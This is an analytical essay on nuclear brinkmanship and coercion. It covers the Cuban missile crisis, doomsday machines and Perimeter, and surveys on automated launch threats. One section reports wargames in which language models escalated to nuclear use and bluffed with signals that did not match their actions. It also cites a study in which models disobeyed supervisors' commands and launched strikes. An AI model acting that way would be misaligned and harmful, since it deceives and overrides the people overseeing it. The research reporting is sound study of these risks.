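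A blockade was unlikely to start a nuclear war at once, but it brought armed forces into contact under commanders neither leader fully controlled. The navy mostly followed its standard procedures, although McNamara had told it to act more gently. An American U-2 drifted into Soviet airspace. On 27 October, a local Soviet commander interpreted his orders more broadly than Moscow had intended, and his men shot down another U-2 over Cuba. That day, the crew of a Soviet submarine also considered firing a nuclear torpedo that the Americans did not know it had, but one of the three officers who had to approve the launch refused.

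Dixit and colleagues model these events as a game of chicken with one round a day. Winning has a payoff of 1 for either side, and losing has a payoff of −1. A disaster would harm each side by some amount between 0 and 10, with all amounts equally likely, and each side knows only its own amount. One side in ten would be harmed by less than 1, and it never concedes because it would rather have the disaster than lose. Dixit and colleagues chose the probabilities of disaster for each day on which neither side concedes themselves, guided by the history.

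Solving the game backwards from the last day gives a threshold for each day. A side concedes if its loss from a disaster would exceed that day's threshold. The threshold falls from 9.9 on 16 October to 1.2 on 28 October, so the sides that fear disaster most drop out first, and only very tough opponents remain when the danger is greatest.

| Date in October | Assumed risk that day if neither side concedes | Chance that each side concedes that day | Chance that disaster has happened by the end of the day |
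|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1% | 1.5% | 1% |
| 20 | 6% | 14% | 11% |
| 22 | 10% | 14% | 19% |
| 24 | 20% | 18% | 30% |
| 26 | 50% | 23% | 46% |
| 27 | 75% | 21% | 53% |
| 28 | 100% | 16% | 58% |

Dixit and colleagues say their inputs are guesses, so the final 58% does not measure how close the world came to nuclear war. The figure depends heavily on the high daily risks at the end, including the certainty of disaster on 28 October. They assumed that certainty because American invasion plans would have gone into effect if Khrushchev had not conceded. They found similar results with maximum costs of disaster from 5 to 20, but a leader who thought nuclear war a thousand times worse than losing the argument over Cuba would fall far outside that range.

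Participants in the Cuban missile crisis disagreed widely about the chance of war. Kennedy put it at 20% on the day the blockade began and, according to one account, later put it between one in three and even. Daniel Ellsberg, then a member of one of the working groups, and his immediate superiors put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, because they thought the United States was so far ahead in nuclear weapons that Khrushchev had to back down. Ellsberg later decided that the higher figures were right, because he hadn't known how far the leaders were losing control. A defender that tries to set the risk at 10% may therefore not know the actual risk to within a factor of ten.

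The model is more useful for explaining why the risk put pressure on both sides, and some details of the crisis fit. On 26 October, Khrushchev privately offered to withdraw the missiles in exchange for a promise not to invade Cuba. His next letter, which he made public, also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Dixit and colleagues think he may have demanded more partly because the navy was enforcing the blockade so mildly. It had boarded one ship and let it continue after a cursory inspection. This made an accident less likely, but it also gave Khrushchev less reason to hurry.

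In the settlement, the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles and bombers from Cuba, and the United States promised not to invade. Kennedy also secretly offered to remove the American missiles in Turkey after a few months, on condition that the Soviet government never mentioned it. These missiles were obsolete and Washington already wanted to replace them with a submarine, but the Turkish government valued them as a sign of American commitment. The model does not allow for such a bargain, because in it either one side concedes or both face disaster.

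It isn't clear how much each part of the offer mattered. The Soviet leadership had decided by 25 October that it would accept a promise not to invade, though it wanted to look for better terms. Khrushchev appears to have decided to back down before he received Kennedy's letter with the offer on Turkey and its deadline of 12 to 24 hours. That timing makes the growing danger and the promise not to invade look more important than the final ultimatum. But we can't tell from it how much Khrushchev was influenced by the danger of losing control and how much by knowing that he was much the weaker side.

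### Somebody still has to choose war

After the Soviet missile hit the U-2 over Cuba, Kennedy still had to decide how to respond. Pauly and McDermott (2023) base an objection to Schelling on this point in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*. They argue that unless a state has built a doomsday machine, an accident can't start a nuclear war until someone decides to use a nuclear weapon. If using one would be irrational before the accident, it is normally irrational afterwards too. They suggest replacing Schelling's slope with a series of ledges, where a climber who slips lands on a lower ledge, perhaps hurt, and can choose whether to climb back up.

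Powell identified this difficulty in 1985, arguing that if leaders remain in control and never choose irrationally, nothing is left to chance, so brinkmanship can't work. Pauly and McDermott want to keep the concept of brinkmanship, so they look for the element of chance in the leader's own decision. A leader who has just suffered an attack may want revenge badly enough to ignore the consequences. The opponent can't predict this, and the leader may not be able to either. They distinguish this from the madman strategy, in which a leader tries to appear irrational.

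Schelling could reply that he had already allowed for most of this. His list of ways into an unintended war includes panic, madness and misjudgement, and he expected governments to make decisions that nobody could forecast. His theory depends on neither side being able to predict the decision, and a person can be as unpredictable as a machine. The submarine officers in 1962 had a choice, but Kennedy and Khrushchev knew nothing about it at the time, so for them the outcome was as much a matter of luck as an engine failure would have been.

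The objection is a bigger problem for the idea that a government can choose the right amount of risk. A government can make accidents more or less likely by deciding how many aircraft to fly and how close to the enemy they go, but it can't control a foreign leader's anger after a collision in the same way. The roundtable that followed the article (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023) includes a summary of research finding that anger makes people readier to take risks and more confident of winning, while fear makes them more cautious. So a threat meant to frighten a challenger that would accept at most a 9% risk of disaster might instead anger it into accepting a risk of up to 20%.

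The historian Marc Trachtenberg doubted that events slip out of control at all. As Hymans and colleagues recount, he pointed out in a 1990 article that the theory of inadvertent war relied to an extraordinary degree on one episode, the crisis of July 1914. He found very little evidence for the usual account, in which military timetables and mobilisations dragged statesmen into a war they did not want. He thought the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, still had control in the final days but had given up trying to keep the peace and let events take their course.

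Other scholars contest that reading, and Trachtenberg debated it with Jack Levy and Thomas Christensen the following year. The Cuban crisis partly supports each side. Leaders clearly lost control of particular ships, aircraft and missile crews. But when an American U-2 strayed over the Soviet Union, Khrushchev only protested, and Washington did not retaliate at once for the U-2 it lost over Cuba. The leaders kept enough control to avoid turning incidents into war. The submarine incident is less reassuring, because the officer who refused to fire was not a leader and had no orders from one about that decision.

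### Whether nuclear threats win concessions

If a shared risk of nuclear war gives a state leverage, states with nuclear weapons ought to get more of what they demand. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann tested this in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), using more than 200 compellent threats that states backed with military force between 1918 and 2001. Threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. *Standoffs*, a chapter of their later book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, partly explains this result: a state can coerce another more easily if it could take what it wants by force, and nuclear weapons are of little use for conquering territory.

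Matthew Kroenig reached a more favourable conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), which studied crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to get its way. His explanation builds on brinkmanship. A state with many more weapons would still suffer terribly in a nuclear war, but less than its opponent, so it can bear more risk. In the running example, cutting the defender's loss in a disaster from 100 to 50 would raise its limit from 10% to 20%.

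The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Sechser and Fuhrmann compared states that had nuclear weapons with states that did not, and looked only at demands for change. Kroenig compared larger arsenals with smaller ones, and counted a state as successful if it achieved its aims, which could include keeping what it had. Nuclear weapons might be poor tools for extracting concessions from countries in general, even if a larger arsenal helps in a confrontation between two nuclear powers. Kroenig's evidence is also more limited than it looks, because his 52 observations come from 20 crises and count each pair of opponents twice, once from each side.

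Both studies face problems that *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) identifies for the whole field: which cases to include, how to handle selection effects, and what would have happened otherwise. Selection is a particular problem here because a state that expects to give way will usually avoid the crisis, so the most frightening threats may leave no crisis to count. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for this and their result held, but nobody can directly observe the demands that states never made or the challenges they abandoned in advance. We can also learn little about deterrence from their finding, because they studied only threats meant to compel.

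Hymans and colleagues report that Fuhrmann and Sechser also call brinkmanship itself a "myth", arguing that leaders in a crisis try to keep control and very rarely give it up on purpose. Kennedy's behaviour largely supports this. In the second week of the Cuban missile crisis, he seems constantly to have favoured the mildest options his advisers discussed. He had accepted some risk by choosing a blockade, but much of the danger came from what other people did against his wishes. This suggests that leaders seldom choose a level of risk in the way the theory recommends. The danger may still have had an effect, since a risk can frighten an opponent even if nobody intended it.

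The contributors to the roundtable disagreed about whether such threats have any effect. Joshua Rovner suggested that they may neither win concessions nor cause escalation. Pauly and McDermott agreed with his reasons in principle but thought the net effect was still unclear. Janice Gross Stein pointed to the war in Ukraine, where the United States neither gave in to President Putin's nuclear threats nor made similar threats of its own. Washington warned that if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon, the response would be severe but conventional. This was again a threat of a deliberate act, but one small enough that Washington might have been willing to carry it out.

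## Handing the decision to a machine

Pauly and McDermott argue that somebody always has to choose nuclear war, with one exception: a state might already have built a doomsday machine. In the running example, the defender yields after a seizure because punishing would leave it worse off. A machine programmed to punish would do so without comparing the outcomes, so the defender has to compare them earlier, when it decides whether to switch the machine on and still expects any challenger that knows about the machine to hold back.

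The strategist Herman Kahn described the purest version in his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a device, buried deep underground, that could kill everyone on earth. A computer would set it off if sensors across the United States detected, for example, five nuclear explosions. The machine had most of the qualities Kahn thought a deterrent should have. It was frightening and fairly cheap, and no enemy could stop it by negotiating. But nobody could control it. One mistake, or one enemy who attacked anyway, would kill everyone, and Kahn thought no government should accept that.

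If the owner can switch such a machine off, the original problem returns, because after a seizure the owner would rather stop it. If the owner can't, nobody can overrule the sensors when they are wrong, as a Soviet officer did in 1983 when he disbelieved a report of American missiles. A government could automate only its signals, as in the rule Sawada and colleagues proposed, but a person would still have to decide whether to use force.

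### Perimeter and the officer in the bunker

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which partly automated the decision to retaliate. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) summarises how it worked.

1. Once somebody had activated the system, a network of sensors monitored radiation, ground shocks and air pressure for signs of a nuclear attack.
2. If the sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, the system checked whether it still had a working communications link to the Soviet leadership.
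3. If the link was dead, the system took this to mean that the leaders had been killed.
4. It then transferred the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

Perimeter therefore automated the transfer of authority and left the launch to a person. The journalist David Hoffman (2009) reports in *The Dead Hand* that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. The official in the bunker would have faced the defender's problem in an extreme form, because launching could no longer save anybody on his side. He might well have launched anyway, out of anger or because he had been ordered to. But an attacker would have had to guess whether he would, much as it would have had to guess about a general secretary.

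Perimeter mainly fixed a different weakness, by making it likely that somebody would be left to order retaliation if an attacker killed the Soviet leaders and cut their communications. Without the system, an attacker might have hoped to prevent retaliation this way.

The system could discourage an attacker only if the attacker knew about it, but the Soviet government did not announce it. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) had already satirized this mistake, with a Soviet doomsday machine that goes into operation a few days before the Americans are to be told about it. In the terms used earlier, a secret machine raises q, the real chance of punishment, but doesn't change p, the challenger's belief about that chance. If the defender in the example installed a secret machine that was certain to punish, challengers would go on seizing the prize, and the defender would lose 100 instead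 of 10 each time.

A secret system can still restrain its owners. In a 2009 *Wired* article, Nicholas Thompson reported the view of Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter. Yarynich thought a leader who received an unclear warning of attack could wait before launching, because retaliation would follow even if the leader died. On his account, the system discouraged hasty Soviet launches more than it discouraged American attacks. This is one insider's recollection, given long afterwards, but it explains why a government might want such a machine and keep it secret.

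A government that wanted others to believe it had automated its weapons would find it hard to offer proof. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), an article for War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz write that states are very unlikely to share a launch system's source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Leaders are also known to dislike giving up personal control. And if automated threats work, a state has reason to claim falsely that it has automated its weapons, to get the benefit without the danger. Schwartz and Horowitz think the claim would be more believable from a government losing a war or an autocrat known to distrust his own officers. A test of the system would also help, as would anything the target's spies could find out.

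### Do people find an automated threat more believable?

No state has openly used an automated launch system to coerce another, so there are no cases to study. Schwartz and Horowitz instead ran three survey experiments in Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance so they could not fit them to the results.

The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine has formally ended, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a member of NATO. President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin keeps the decision to launch. In the other, he announces that an artificial intelligence system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence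 agencies have confirmed his orders.

Schwartz and Horowitz asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and whether Britain should join in crossing it. They asked separately how likely Russia was to launch by mistake. The table compares the automated threat with the one under Putin's control.

| Sample | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying it | Belief in an accidental launch |
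|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Slightly lower, but possibly by chance | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No clear difference | 9 points lower | No clear difference |

In the first sample, 20% strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the human-controlled one. The description of the automated threat shown to that sample said that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. The later surveys dropped this sentence because a real system might include an override. Its removal may be why the effect on support was weaker in the second public sample.

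The politicians put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% under both threats, yet they were less willing to defy the automated one. This is odd because, under the formula in the running example, only the target's estimate of the chance should matter, so equal estimates should produce equal willingness. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimate for the machine, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. If so, they were reacting to uncertainty about the risk as well as to the risk itself. Another suggestion is that an unprecedented machine gave them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down, which fits the earlier finding that leaders suffer less for retreating when they can point to new information. With 117 respondents, the difference could also be partly luck.

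In an earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop* (2025), respondents first read a scenario in which Putin issued only an ambiguous warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. After that warning, 35% of the first public sample thought Russia was more likely than not to use nuclear weapons, compared with 56% after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind. Among the politicians, the average estimate of the likelihood was 34.3% for the ambiguous warning, 38.5% for the explicit threat under Putin's control and 39.1% for the automated one. Nearly all of the increase came from mentioning nuclear weapons rather than from putting them under a computer's control.

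In the same comparison, explicit threats caused a backlash, making the public see Russia as more dangerous, want more military spending and become less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to make this worse, but found no significant difference between the automated threat and the human-controlled one. Any explicit nuclear threat had already raised fear of Russia so high that it could rise little further. Announcing an automated threat would therefore provoke little more backlash if a government was already threatening openly, though it would provoke one if the government had only hinted.

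These results assume that the target believes the machine exists, because intelligence agencies confirmed it in the survey's scenario. A real government would first have to prove that the machine was not a bluff, so the effects outside a survey are probably smaller. Schwartz and Horowitz call shifts of 9 to 13 points "meaningful but modest", and argue that NATO countries should not build such systems.

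### When both sides bind themselves

In the surveys, only one side hands its decision to a machine. Likewise, only one driver in the game of chicken could remove his option to retreat. If both can do this, each has a reason to do it first.

*The Commitment Races Problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019), an online essay, describes a problem for AI systems and other agents that choose whatever has the best consequences. Such an agent yields to any commitment already in place, since resisting would only make things worse for it. Others therefore gain by committing before it does. It also gains by committing before it learns what they have done, because knowing would give it a reason to yield. This pushes everyone to commit early and with little thought, possibly to incompatible demands. Kokotajlo was especially worried about agents that can predict one another. An agent that foresees another's commitment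 may yield before the other visibly acts, so the race can begin in their reasoning about each other.

Adding an opening move to Slantchev's game gives a rough estimate of the damage. Each side decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to remove its option of backing down. If only one side does, it gets 1 and the other yields and gets −1. If both do, they crash and each gets −5. If neither does, they play the ordinary game, worth −0.2 to each. If c is the chance that the opponent binds itself, binding oneself is worth 1 − 6c and staying free is worth −0.2 − 0.8c. These are equal when c is about 23%, which is how often each side binds itself in the solution that treats both alike. The device would help either side if it alone had it, but when both have it, the chance of a crash rises from 4% to 7.7% and each side's average payoff falls from −0.2 to about −0.38.

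Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a fix in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. They imagine players who each hand the game over to a representative, such as a computer program, and trust it to play well. Before the game, the players may agree to change the representatives' instructions. The change is "safe" if it leaves every player at least as well off as under the original instructions, however the representatives would have played, so nobody has to forecast what they will do. In one example, two countries' representatives make claims to territory, and conflicting claims lead to war. The countries can instruct them to make the same claims as before but without armies, so that a conflict does less damage.

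Applied to threats, this means that each side's machine keeps choosing as if the usual disaster would follow, but carries out something milder. Suppose both drivers secretly fit better bumpers, so that each loses 2 instead of 5 in a crash, but their machines still play as if each would lose 5.

| Situation | Chance of a crash | Average payoff for each side |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side can bind itself | 4% | −0.20 |
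| Both can | 7.7% | −0.38 |
| Both can, a crash costs 2, and the machines play as if it cost 5 | 7.7% | −0.15 |
| Both can, a crash costs 2, and the players act on that | 40% | −0.80 |

The third row is the safe improvement. The players still race to commit and crash as often as before, but each crash does less damage. In the last row, the players adjust to the milder crash by binding themselves 60% of the time instead of 23%, and both end up much worse off than if nobody had fitted the bumpers.

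The proposal depends on the machines keeping to the old behaviour, and on each side being sure that the other's machine will. This would be difficult for governments, because their leaders would know the real stakes and would be tempted to make their own machines bolder if they could reprogram them quietly. Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé (2024) later studied programs that can read each other's code and renegotiate to avoid a bad outcome. They found that, under fairly mild conditions, each player would want its program to do this. But Schwartz and Horowitz expect states to keep the code of their launch systems secret. The idea is therefore a long way from use among nuclear powers, though it seems more promising for software agents whose makers can inspect one another's programs.

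### What a machine that reasons does with a threat

Kahn's machine and Perimeter both followed fixed rules. Schwartz and Horowitz likewise base their argument on the premise that computers don't take into account how ruinous it would be to carry out a threat, unless somebody has programmed them to. If a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, controls the response, it can weigh the situation when the moment comes, as the defender in the example does, and may decide that the threat is not worth carrying out. Giving it control therefore leaves the choice open, much as appointing a new official would.

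In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how such models behave in a nuclear crisis by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models' developers have since released more capable ones.

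Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move and then chose a public signal and a private action. The signal and the action did not have to match, so a model could bluff or do more than it had announced. The players chose at the same time, from a list that ran from complete surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. In 12 of the games, the scenario set a deadline.

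At least one side made some kind of nuclear signal in every game, and both sides did in 95% of games. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
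| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

News reports sometimes confused these levels. In King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), the 95% figure counts threats, but Common Dreams reported that the models decided to deploy nuclear weapons in 95% of the scenarios. Actual use was still very common. Common Dreams also quotes Payne as saying that tactical weapons were used in almost all games, which is compatible with the table because a game counts even if only one of the two players used them.

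Each model filled 14 of the 42 seats, and the percentages for all-out war represent three cases. Gemini chose it once. The other two cases came from Payne's simulated accidents. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the accidents turned both into all-out war. (Some of Payne's footnotes describe these as the model's own choices, but his main text makes clear that they were not.) This illustrates Schelling's curved slope, because GPT-5.2 had described its campaign as strictly limited but had escalated far enough that one accident could turn it into all-out war.

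The models used signals in ways that Schelling would have recognised. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. At middle levels, where nuclear weapons came in, it went further than announced 70% of the time, and its opponents failed to adjust. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 announced and practised restraint, and lost every game to other models. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won 75%. In one of these, it had looked restrained for 18 turns before it struck, so a rival that judged its threats by its record would have been badly wrong.

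Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions whose aftermath Payne could observe, and after only 18% of uses of tactical weapons. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession in any game. The most accommodating move any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of actions. The 25% may therefore reflect a general habit of not conceding rather than a response to being threatened, which would make it weaker evidence against nuclear coercion, even between these models.

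Payne also concludes that conflict can speed up instead of settling down when both sides are credible. His clearest example is a game Claude played against itself. Both sides had high credibility, they crossed the nuclear threshold on turn 4, and the game ended on turn 7. But both sides also had high credibility when GPT-5.2 played itself, and that game lasted 40 turns. One game of each is too few to support a general rule.

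Some of the models' behaviour came from the instructions and scenarios they were given. Payne's instructions gave each leader a personality, and one leader was meant to be unpredictable. When Gemini wrote that its "intuitive" style and bravado were tools, it was partly describing its assigned role. In the scenarios about a rising power, the models talked about seizing a chance that might not return. Payne counts this as support for an existing theory, but Claude noted at one point that the scenario itself had described the chance that way. As Payne acknowledges, deadlines were also tied to particular storylines, so the effect of time pressure is hard to separate from the effect of the plot.

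Other wargames have also found that AI models escalate, though none repeated Payne's. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which five older models ran the foreign policies of invented countries. All five escalated to some extent, sometimes suddenly, but they rarely used nuclear weapons. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 later models and found that some disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes, and that better reasoning did not remove the problem. According to Payne's summary, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found models more aggressive than human national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

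The same literature gives reasons to distrust any single figure. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it a second time, changed what the models decided. In another study, by Touchent, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. The benchmark uses repeated runs and shuffles the order of the answers to reduce this sort of noise. If the choice of language can change the decision, the owner of such a machine doesn't know q, and the target has no sound way to arrive at p.

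AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a commentary from June 2026, describes further obstacles to giving AI systems the decision. Nobody has data from nuclear wars to train them on. An enemy could also try to manipulate such a system through its inputs, and researchers have found it very hard to make AI systems resist this. This is a serious flaw in a deterrent, because a challenger that thought it could fool the machine into holding fire would have little reason to fear it.

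The wargames show that we cannot assume a current type of AI system will reliably carry out threats or reliably be cautious. Either property would have to come from training and testing that these general-purpose models had not had. Simulations of this kind cannot show what a government would do, or what a model would do if it controlled real weapons and had been trained for the job. Text in a game has no real consequences, and the models may have been continuing a familiar kind of story about nuclear crises.

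### Promises to keep humans in control

According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the United States, China, Britain and France have each made some public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. In late 2024, President Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that AI should not have authority over their use. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast said that, to their knowledge, President Trump had not rescinded the agreement. According to AI Frontiers, Section 1638 of the American defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year also calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions.

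These commitments fall short of a treaty. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* still asks the major nuclear states for a formal and ideally binding commitment, and suggests technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Schwartz and Horowitz also favour a binding agreement, which each country would write into its own law, although they think it might be impossible to verify. They propose that states threaten sanctions against anyone found building an automated launch system. They also want nuclear states to strengthen their second-strike capability, because a government that is sure it could retaliate after a surprise attack has less need for a dead hand.

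A government could promise that a human will make the final decision and still operate something very like Perimeter, which, as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, kept a person in the loop. Such a promise also does not cover the advice that person receives. An official with a few minutes to decide and a computer recommending a launch may have little more than formal control.

Verification is less of a problem for the threats that Schwartz and Horowitz worry about most. A state can hide an automated system kept as insurance against a surprise attack, but not one it wants to use for coercion, because the threat works only if the target hears about it. Russia, for example, could not frighten NATO away from Estonia with a system it denied having. A state that had signed a ban would therefore have to say it was breaking the ban, truthfully or not, before it could gain anything from the threat.

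## Seeming willing, or becoming willing, to act against one's interest

A defender that lets people decide whether to carry out its threat can still try to change what challengers think of those people. In the running example, a challenger seizes the prize because it expects the defender to choose the smaller loss. The defender may be unable to change its losses, but it can make the challenger doubt that it will choose the smaller one.

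Daniel Ellsberg set out this idea in public lectures in Boston in March 1959. One of them, reprinted as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), describes a game in which a victim can resist or comply and a threatener can accept the outcome or punish. The threatener has four main ways to make it plausible that he would carry out a punishment that also hurts him. He can bind himself to punish, or put up a forfeit that he loses by backing down, as a leader does by risking audience costs. He can also leave the victim unsure what a rational threatener would do, or appear irrational, as Ellsberg thought Hitler really was.

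*Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus, 2019) summarises another of the lectures, "The Political Uses of Madness", which describes two ways of seeming mad. One is to be unpredictable, so that the victim thinks the threatener "at least 1% likely to do anything". A 1% chance deters only if the punishment would be about ten times as ruinous as in the running example. The other is to be predictable but want unusual things. If the defender hated yielding enough to count it as a loss of 200, punishing at a loss of 100 would be its sensible choice, even if it looked crazy to others.

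According to History News Network, Ellsberg gave two lectures on blackmail and madness that year to Henry Kissinger's seminar at Harvard. Ten years later, Kissinger was national security adviser to President Nixon and was helping him look mad. Ellsberg does not believe Nixon got the idea from him, and he told McManus he had meant it as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave.

### Nixon and the alert of October 1969

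Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, recalled him explaining his "Madman Theory". Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to believe that he "might do anything to stop the war", and he expected their leader, Ho Chi Minh, to be in Paris within two days begging for peace.

The National Security Archive's *The Movement and the “Madman”* (2023), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, traces this confidence to President Eisenhower, under whom Nixon had been vice president. Eisenhower believed he had helped end the Korean War in 1953 by warning China through the Indian prime minister that he would use nuclear weapons. When he repeated the story to President Johnson in 1965, State Department officials searched the files and found no record of so specific a warning. In his notes, Eisenhower's secretary of state recorded only telling the Indian prime minister that the United States would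 probably fight harder if the armistice talks failed. Nixon's confidence may therefore have rested on a nuclear threat that was never made.

After taking office in January 1969, Nixon wanted the Soviet Union to press North Vietnam to make concessions. That spring he ordered the navy to practise laying mines, hoping that Hanoi would fear a blockade of its ports. Hanoi did not give way, and in July he privately warned it that he would resort to "any means necessary" if there was no settlement by 1 November. His staff planned a campaign of mining and bombing, and one planning paper included two options for using nuclear weapons. In October Nixon called off the campaign, partly because he feared it would inflame the antiwar demonstrations due that month and the next, and ordered a secret nuclear alert instead.

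The alert ran from 13 to 30 October. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's order to Strategic Air Command, *Increased Readiness Posture* (1969), required actions that would be "discernible to the Soviets but should not be threatening". The command stopped its training flights so that more bombers could stand ready on the ground. Other forces kept radio silence, sent as many missile submarines to sea as they could, moved warships in several oceans and shadowed Soviet merchant ships heading for North Vietnam. In the last few days of the alert, B-52s carrying nuclear weapons flew circuits over eastern Alaska. The Pentagon considered flying more reconnaissance missions along the Soviet border but decided the risk of an incident was too high, according to *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002).

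American intelligence agencies watched for a reaction and saw very little. The CIA's *Possible Communist Reactions to US Military Readiness Tests* (1969), a memorandum dated 27 October, found only one kind of Soviet activity that seemed clearly related to the alert, and censors have blacked out what it was. Two Soviet warships had also turned back in the Red Sea, probably in part because three American ships had appeared nearby. But a coup in Somalia had just given both navies another reason to be in the area. The CIA saw no general alert in the Soviet Union and no mention of the American one in Soviet media or diplomacy.

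The memorandum is not conclusive, because it is dated around the time the armed flights began. Still, the National Security Archive knows of no Soviet memoir or other Soviet source that shows awareness of the alert. It also reports that Moscow did not change its policy on Vietnam and Hanoi did not change its position in the peace talks.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that State Department historians with full access to the classified record found no definitive explanation for the alert. Nixon may have wanted to frighten Moscow into helping over Vietnam, or to deter a Soviet nuclear strike on China, which was then in a border dispute with the Soviet Union. The evidence for Vietnam seems stronger. Haldeman wrote in his diary on 17 October that Kissinger had "all sorts of signal-type activity" under way to jar the Soviets and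 the North Vietnamese, and the planning documents refer to the 1 November deadline. Soviet analysts had neither source, so if they noticed the bombers, they had to guess which of several disputes the alert was about.

The instructions also worked against Nixon's purpose. He wanted to look out of control, but his officers carried out an orderly programme designed not to alarm anyone. Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, judge the alert ineffective and dangerous. One danger was that an annual exercise, in which commanders practised sending orders to use nuclear weapons, was due at the same time. A defence intelligence official worried that the Soviets might intercept such an order while also noticing bombers standing down and radios going silent. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, limited the exercise to officials in Washington.

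### When it helps to seem mad

McManus sorts perceived madness by whether a leader seems to calculate rationally but have extreme preferences, or not to weigh consequences at all. She also sorts it by whether it seems limited to certain issues and provocations or part of the leader's whole character. The table shows how she expects each kind of madness to affect a leader's chance of getting his way, and the case she uses for each.

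| How opponents see the leader | Limited to certain issues or provocations | Present all the time |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, with extreme preferences | Helpful (Hitler over the Sudetenland, 1938) | Harmful (Saddam Hussein against the George W. Bush administration) |
| Does not weigh consequences | Possibly helpful (Khrushchev over Berlin) | Harmful (Muammar al-Qaddafi against the Reagan administration) |

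All four kinds of madness make the threat more believable, but they differ in whether the opponent expects to be safe after complying. Suppose the challenger in the running example thinks the defender would punish a seizure with probability p, but might also attack without provocation with probability u. Seizing is still worth 10 − 110p, but holding back is now worth −100u instead of 0, so the challenger holds back only if p is above (10 + 100u)/110. At u = 5%, the threshold rises from 9% to about 14%. If the leader is so erratic that p and u are equal, the challenger seizes unless attack is certain, because holding back doesn't make an attack less likely.

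Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, wrote in September 1938 that the fate of hundreds of millions depended on one man who was "half mad". After meeting Hitler, he told his cabinet that he had seen no signs of insanity. McManus argues that British officials thought Hitler had extreme preferences about uniting Germans, and that they gave up the Sudetenland because they believed, or at least hoped, that these preferences stopped there. Seeming extreme helped Hitler only while the British thought his demands had a limit. Six months later he occupied Prague, where few Germans lived, and Britain soon promised to defend Poland.

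McManus uses these cases to check whether her theory is plausible, since other things also affected each outcome. *Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus 2019) tests it more broadly, using news reports to measure leaders' reputations for madness and comparing how they fared. A reputation for madness made others more likely to challenge a leader. In crises that had already begun, it sometimes hurt and, under certain conditions, may have helped. McManus attributes the harm to the same problem of assurance. However, journalists may call a leader mad because he keeps getting into disputes, which is a problem for a measure based on news reports. An LSE (2017) account of an early version of the work adds that leaders who really are mad are likely to make strategic mistakes.

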